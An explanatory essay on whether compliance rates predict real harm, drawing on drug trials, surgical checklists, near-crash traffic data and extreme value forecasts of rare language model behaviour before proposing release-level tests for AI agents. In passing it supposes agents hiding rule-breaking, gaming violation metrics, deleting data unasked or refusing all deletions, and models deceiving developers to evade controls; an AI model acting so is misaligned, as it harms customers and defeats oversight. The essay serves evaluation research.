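The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this assumption. According to *Preliminary report* (1989), researchers first tried the drugs on 2,309 patients and suppressed the irregular heartbeats in 1,727 (75%). They then randomly assigned those 1,727 patients to an active drug or a placebo. The table shows the results for encainide and flecainide after an average of ten months.

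| Outcome | Drug (730 patients) | Placebo (725 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Death from arrhythmia or non-fatal cardiac arrest | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) |
| Death from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) |

The drugs caused about one additional death for every 22 patients, and the researchers stopped that part of the trial. The irregular heartbeats did predict death, and the drugs did suppress them, at least at first. But the drugs must also have harmed patients in some other way.

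An AI developer could make a similar mistake. Suppose sessions in which an agent breaks a rule cause more harm than other sessions. Training the agent not to break that rule could still increase harm if the training also taught the agent to hide what it was doing.

CAST shows only that the surrogate failed for these drugs in these patients. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 review, argues that doctors wrongly extended the result to people with other heart conditions. Likewise, one failure of a compliance rate wouldn't show that it fails to predict every harm or fails for every kind of training.

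### Surgical checklists in Ontario

Hospitals have tested something closer to a compliance rate. In 2009, researchers reported that a 19-item World Health Organization (WHO) checklist for surgical teams reduced hospital deaths from 1.5% to 0.8%. In July 2010, Ontario began requiring its hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist, and reported use across the province never fell below 98% from then on.

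*Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals before and after each hospital adopted a checklist. Deaths within 30 days of surgery or before leaving hospital fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, and complications fell from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant. The confidence interval for the odds of death runs from a 20% fall to a 3% rise, which excludes the near-halving of deaths in the WHO study but not a smaller benefit.

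In Longwoods' *I want the Safe Surgery Checklist to be used in my operation!*, Bryce Taylor, who had helped lead Toronto's part of the WHO study, and three colleagues argued that nobody had audited Ontario's reported compliance and that some surgeons treated the checklist dismissively. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely* covers an editorial by Leape, of the Harvard School of Public Health, that accompanied the Ontario study. If Taylor and his colleagues are right, Ontario's results are weak evidence about the effect of using the checklist properly, but they show that reported compliance can be nearly perfect without a clear fall in deaths.

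Taylor and colleagues also argued that the many low-risk operations could hide a benefit in riskier ones. The data give little support to this, because the death rate after emergency operations fell from 4.51% to 4.12%, a relative fall of about 9%, which is similar to the fall for all operations. Another objection was that Urbach and colleagues measured outcomes too soon after hospitals adopted the checklist, but comparisons over longer periods gave similar results.

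The p-value of 0.07 for deaths means that if the checklist had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed about 7% of the time. Taylor and colleagues misread it when they argued that we can be 93% confident that 70 people died because surgeons hadn't used the checklist.

They also cited Scotland, where hospitals had local champions and continuing support. Surgical death rates there had been flat for three years, then fell by an average of 0.06 percentage points a year. This is encouraging, but other changes could have contributed, and Ontario's death rate also fell by 0.06 points in its single before-and-after comparison.

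Comparing operations within a hospital can exaggerate a checklist's benefit. At a Dutch hospital that Urbach and colleagues cite, staff fully completed the checklist in 39% of operations. Compared with before the hospital introduced the checklist, the odds of death were 77% lower for those patients but 57% higher for patients whose teams didn't complete it at all. Skipping a checklist is unlikely to be that dangerous. Teams may skip it more often when a patient needs surgery urgently, and such patients are already more likely to die.

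### How traffic researchers validated near misses

The 100-Car study recorded everyday driving in American cars fitted with cameras and sensors. *Evaluating the Relationship Between Near-Crashes and Crashes* (Guo, Klauer and colleagues, 2010) used 68 crashes and 760 near-crashes from these recordings. It defined a near-crash as an event in which someone had to brake or steer nearly as hard as the vehicle allowed to avoid a collision.

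Guo and colleagues proposed that near-crashes can stand in for crashes if the two have similar causes and their frequencies are strongly related under different conditions. Drivers with more near-crashes had more crashes, with a crash frequency 1.23 times as high for each additional near-crash.

But the number of near-crashes per crash varied with traffic density, bends and the road surface. When Guo and colleagues combined near-crashes with crashes, their estimates were more precise, but the risk factors they tested always looked less dangerous than with crashes alone. The combined measure is therefore useful for identifying dangerous behaviour, because anything that looks risky is probably at least that risky, but it is less useful for showing that a behaviour is safe.

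Near-crashes and crashes may also have different causes. Drivers reacted in 95% of near-crashes but 66% of crashes. In conflicts with the vehicle ahead, they reacted in all 377 near-crashes but in five of 14 crashes. Part of this gap comes from the definition of a near-crash, which requires someone to take evasive action. The definition also means that near-crashes mostly involve people who noticed the danger in time. Later analysis of the same recordings found a severe mismatch between near-crashes and crashes in which a driver hit the vehicle ahead.

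*Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes*, a more recent paper from Virginia Tech, supports using near-crashes of high or moderate severity as stand-ins for crashes.

Phones and cars can now supply far more data. *From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026) compared hard braking recorded through Google's Android Auto with police-reported crashes on roads in California and Virginia. Stretches with more hard braking had more crashes, even after adjusting for features such as road type and ramps. One California freeway merge with more than 80 crashes in ten years had a hard-braking rate more than 70 times the average for the state's freeways.

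A doubling of hard braking went with about 17% more crashes in Virginia but only 1% more in California, assuming the model uses natural logarithms. A city therefore couldn't safely use one state's results to predict crashes in another. The braking data came from a recent month and the crash data from earlier years, so the study can't show whether reducing hard braking would reduce crashes.

### From common events to rare ones

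Extreme value theory is a branch of statistics that estimates how often very rare events occur. Engineers can use it to estimate the size of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. Traffic researchers use it to estimate crashes from near misses.

They often start with time to collision, the number of seconds before two vehicles would collide if neither changed speed or direction. A short time means a close call, and zero means a crash. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) describes how researchers fit a curve, called a generalised Pareto distribution, to the closest calls and extend it to zero. If they count every encounter below a threshold of u seconds as a near miss, the estimated chance that one becomes a crash is

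(1 + ξu/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ describes how far near misses typically fall below the threshold, and ξ describes how quickly extreme cases become rarer. As ξ approaches zero, the formula becomes e^(−u/σ), and σ becomes the average distance below the threshold.

Suppose a junction has 2,000 near misses a year below the threshold of 1.5 seconds, and they fall below it by 0.2 seconds on average. With ξ at zero, the formula predicts 2,000 × e^(−7.5), or about 1.1 crashes a year. If the average is 0.25 seconds instead, the forecast more than quadruples, to about 5.0.

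*The extreme value theory approach to safety estimation*, by Songchitruksa and Tarko, applies the theory to right-angle collisions at traffic signals. Their method produces estimates without crash records, and they found a promising relationship between these estimates and past crashes. *Freeway safety estimation using extreme value theory approaches* compares two versions of the method using 4,189 lane changes.

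All of these forecasts assume that crashes are more extreme versions of near misses. But a crash in which the driver was looking at a phone and never braked may have a different cause from the near misses of attentive drivers who stopped just in time. A forecast based on those near misses could then be precise but wrong.

### Forecasting rare language model behaviour

AI developers also need to predict events that are too rare to appear in a small test. A developer might test a model on 1,000 prompts, then release it to users who send billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) used extreme value theory to estimate what such tests miss.

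Their equivalent of time to collision is the elicitation probability, the chance that a model's answer to a given prompt shows the unwanted behaviour. A prompt that produces dangerous instructions once in 10,000 attempts would almost certainly pass a single test but is still riskier than one that produces them once in a billion.

Jones and colleagues measured this probability for each test prompt and used the ten highest values to estimate how risky the worst prompt would be in a larger set. For a prompt with probability p, they assumed that −log p shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. An invented example shows how this works:

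| Number of prompts | Chance that the riskiest prompt produces the behaviour |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 (forecast) |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 (forecast) |

The exponent falls from 6 to 4 between the first two rows, so the method multiplies it by two-thirds again for each later row.

Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts requesting dangerous chemical and biological information to forecast the highest risk among 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close. Their method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

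Tiny risks can also add up across many prompts. If 200,000 prompts each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing harmful instructions, there is an 86% chance that at least one will.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence or keyword, because sampling enough full answers takes a lot of compute. In a smaller experiment with full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the team predicted whether the riskiest prompt would succeed more than half the time, and was right in 75% of cases. The team also forecast how often models would choose power-seeking or similar actions, but only in multiple-choice questions.

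The biggest limitation is that the test prompts and the later prompts came from the same source. Real attackers change their prompts when a model refuses, and ordinary users find new uses for a model. The larger sets were also at most 1,000 times the size of the tests, a much smaller increase than the one from testing to release.

Replaying real conversations, as Williams and colleagues later did at OpenAI, avoids part of this problem. But both methods forecast violations, not harm.

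### A procedure for AI systems

To test a compliance rate, a developer should first name a harm that people can recognise without reading the usage policy. For a coding agent, this could be the loss of customer data that nobody asked the agent to delete. "Unsafe behaviour" is too vague, and a count of all incidents could hide a rise in one serious kind.

The developer also needs to log exposure, which here means sessions in which the agent had permission to delete data. Dividing the harm count by all sessions could make a new release look more dangerous only because more customers trusted it with important files.

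The developer should then weight violations by severity, since deleting a database is much worse than leaving a temporary file behind. The relative risks used to calculate an attributable fraction could supply these weights if earlier releases provide enough data. Otherwise, experts would have to estimate them. Either way, the developer should fix the weights before looking at the harm data used for the test, so that nobody can choose weights to produce a good result.

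Harm should be measured using records that don't depend on the policy. If the same AI judge decides whether an agent broke a rule and whether it caused harm, its two judgments will be correlated even if the judge is often wrong. Customer complaints, restored backups and insurance claims would be better sources. Investigators should also check for harm in sessions that the judge marked as compliant, because an agent can do damage without breaking a written rule.

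The most important step is to compare how violations and harm change across releases. Developers could give each new version to a random half of customers for a few weeks while the rest keep the old one. Comparing the two groups would separate the release's effects on violations and harm from changes in what customers do. Each release would then be one trial, and a developer with several products could run several trials at once.

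These trials would have to be large. If the old version causes 350 harms in its half of the trial, there is about an 80% chance of detecting a 20% reduction. With only 35 harms, a reduction of that size would usually be hard to distinguish from random variation.

Developers should also check for displacement. An agent that refuses to delete anything may lead customers to write their own deletion scripts, which could destroy more data. They may also switch to another company's agent, whose actions the original developer can't observe. Independent researchers or a regulator would need data from several companies to measure the effect of switching.

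Finally, developers need to repeat the test once they start training models to improve the score. A violation might predict harm well until a model learns to avoid the violation without avoiding the harm. Keeping some test cases out of training would help reveal this, but only new harm data can show whether the score still predicts harm.

### An invented example with five releases

Suppose that a company releases five versions of its coding agent and records 10 million sessions with each. All the numbers here are invented.

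| Release | Sessions with a violation | Harms in those sessions | Harms in other sessions | Total harms | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 250 | 950 | 1,200 | 5.0 |
| B | 3% | 150 | 850 | 1,000 | 5.7 |
| C | 4% | 200 | 800 | 1,000 | 6.0 |
| D | 2% | 120 | 1,080 | 1,200 | 5.4 |
| E | 1% | 80 | 1,020 | 1,100 | 7.8 |

Within every release, a session with a violation is at least five times as likely to cause harm as one without, so the company could reasonably use violations to decide which sessions to investigate.

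The change in the violation rate nevertheless does not predict the change in total harm. Across all four changes, the correlation between them is exactly zero. For example, violations fell by two percentage points both from A to B and from C to D, but harm fell by 200 in the first case and rose by 200 in the second.

Most of the harm came from sessions without violations, and the number of harms in those sessions changed for other reasons. Customers may have let release D work with more valuable data, or its training may have replaced visible violations with mistakes that the policy didn't cover.

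Reducing violations could still be useful despite this result. If violations caused all of the extra risk in release A, cutting them from 5% to 3% would prevent about 80 harms, a reduction that larger changes elsewhere could easily hide. Testing C and D on randomly chosen customers during the same weeks would help distinguish these explanations.

Four changes are also too few to validate a score, even if the result looks good. If two unrelated, normally distributed quantities were each measured four times, one would appear to explain more than half of the variation in the other about 29% of the time.

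### What no recorded harm can show

A developer's tests may show no harm. By the rule of three, if n independent sessions produce no harm, we can be 95% confident that the true rate of harm is below about 3/n. This is because, if each session has probability p of causing harm, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives a p of about 3/n, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

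Ten thousand sessions without harm are consistent with a harm rate as high as 3 in 10,000. At that rate, if customers run a million sessions a day, about 300 a day would cause harm. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about 3 million sessions without harm.

The rule also requires the sessions to be independent and similar to real use. Running 100 slightly different versions of each of 100 tasks provides less evidence than running 10,000 unrelated tasks. And if the tests exclude persistent attackers, the limit can't be used to estimate how often those attackers will succeed.

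### What data exist and what the law requires

Developers already have much of the data needed to count violations and measure exposure, including automated grades and session logs. Public data on harm are much scarcer, and researchers can't calculate rates from existing incident lists.

New state laws require AI developers to report some safety incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state. They have 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These incidents include deaths or injuries caused by loss of control of a model, as well as some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. New York has passed a similar law with a 72-hour deadline.

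The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to track serious incidents and report them without undue delay. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and violations of fundamental rights.

These duties should reveal some severe cases, but they don't provide the data needed to test a compliance rate. Many smaller harms fall outside the definitions, and the incident rules don't require companies to report how many sessions they ran. AI developers could publish that number for each release, as Waymo does with its mileage, along with the harms they found and how they looked for them.
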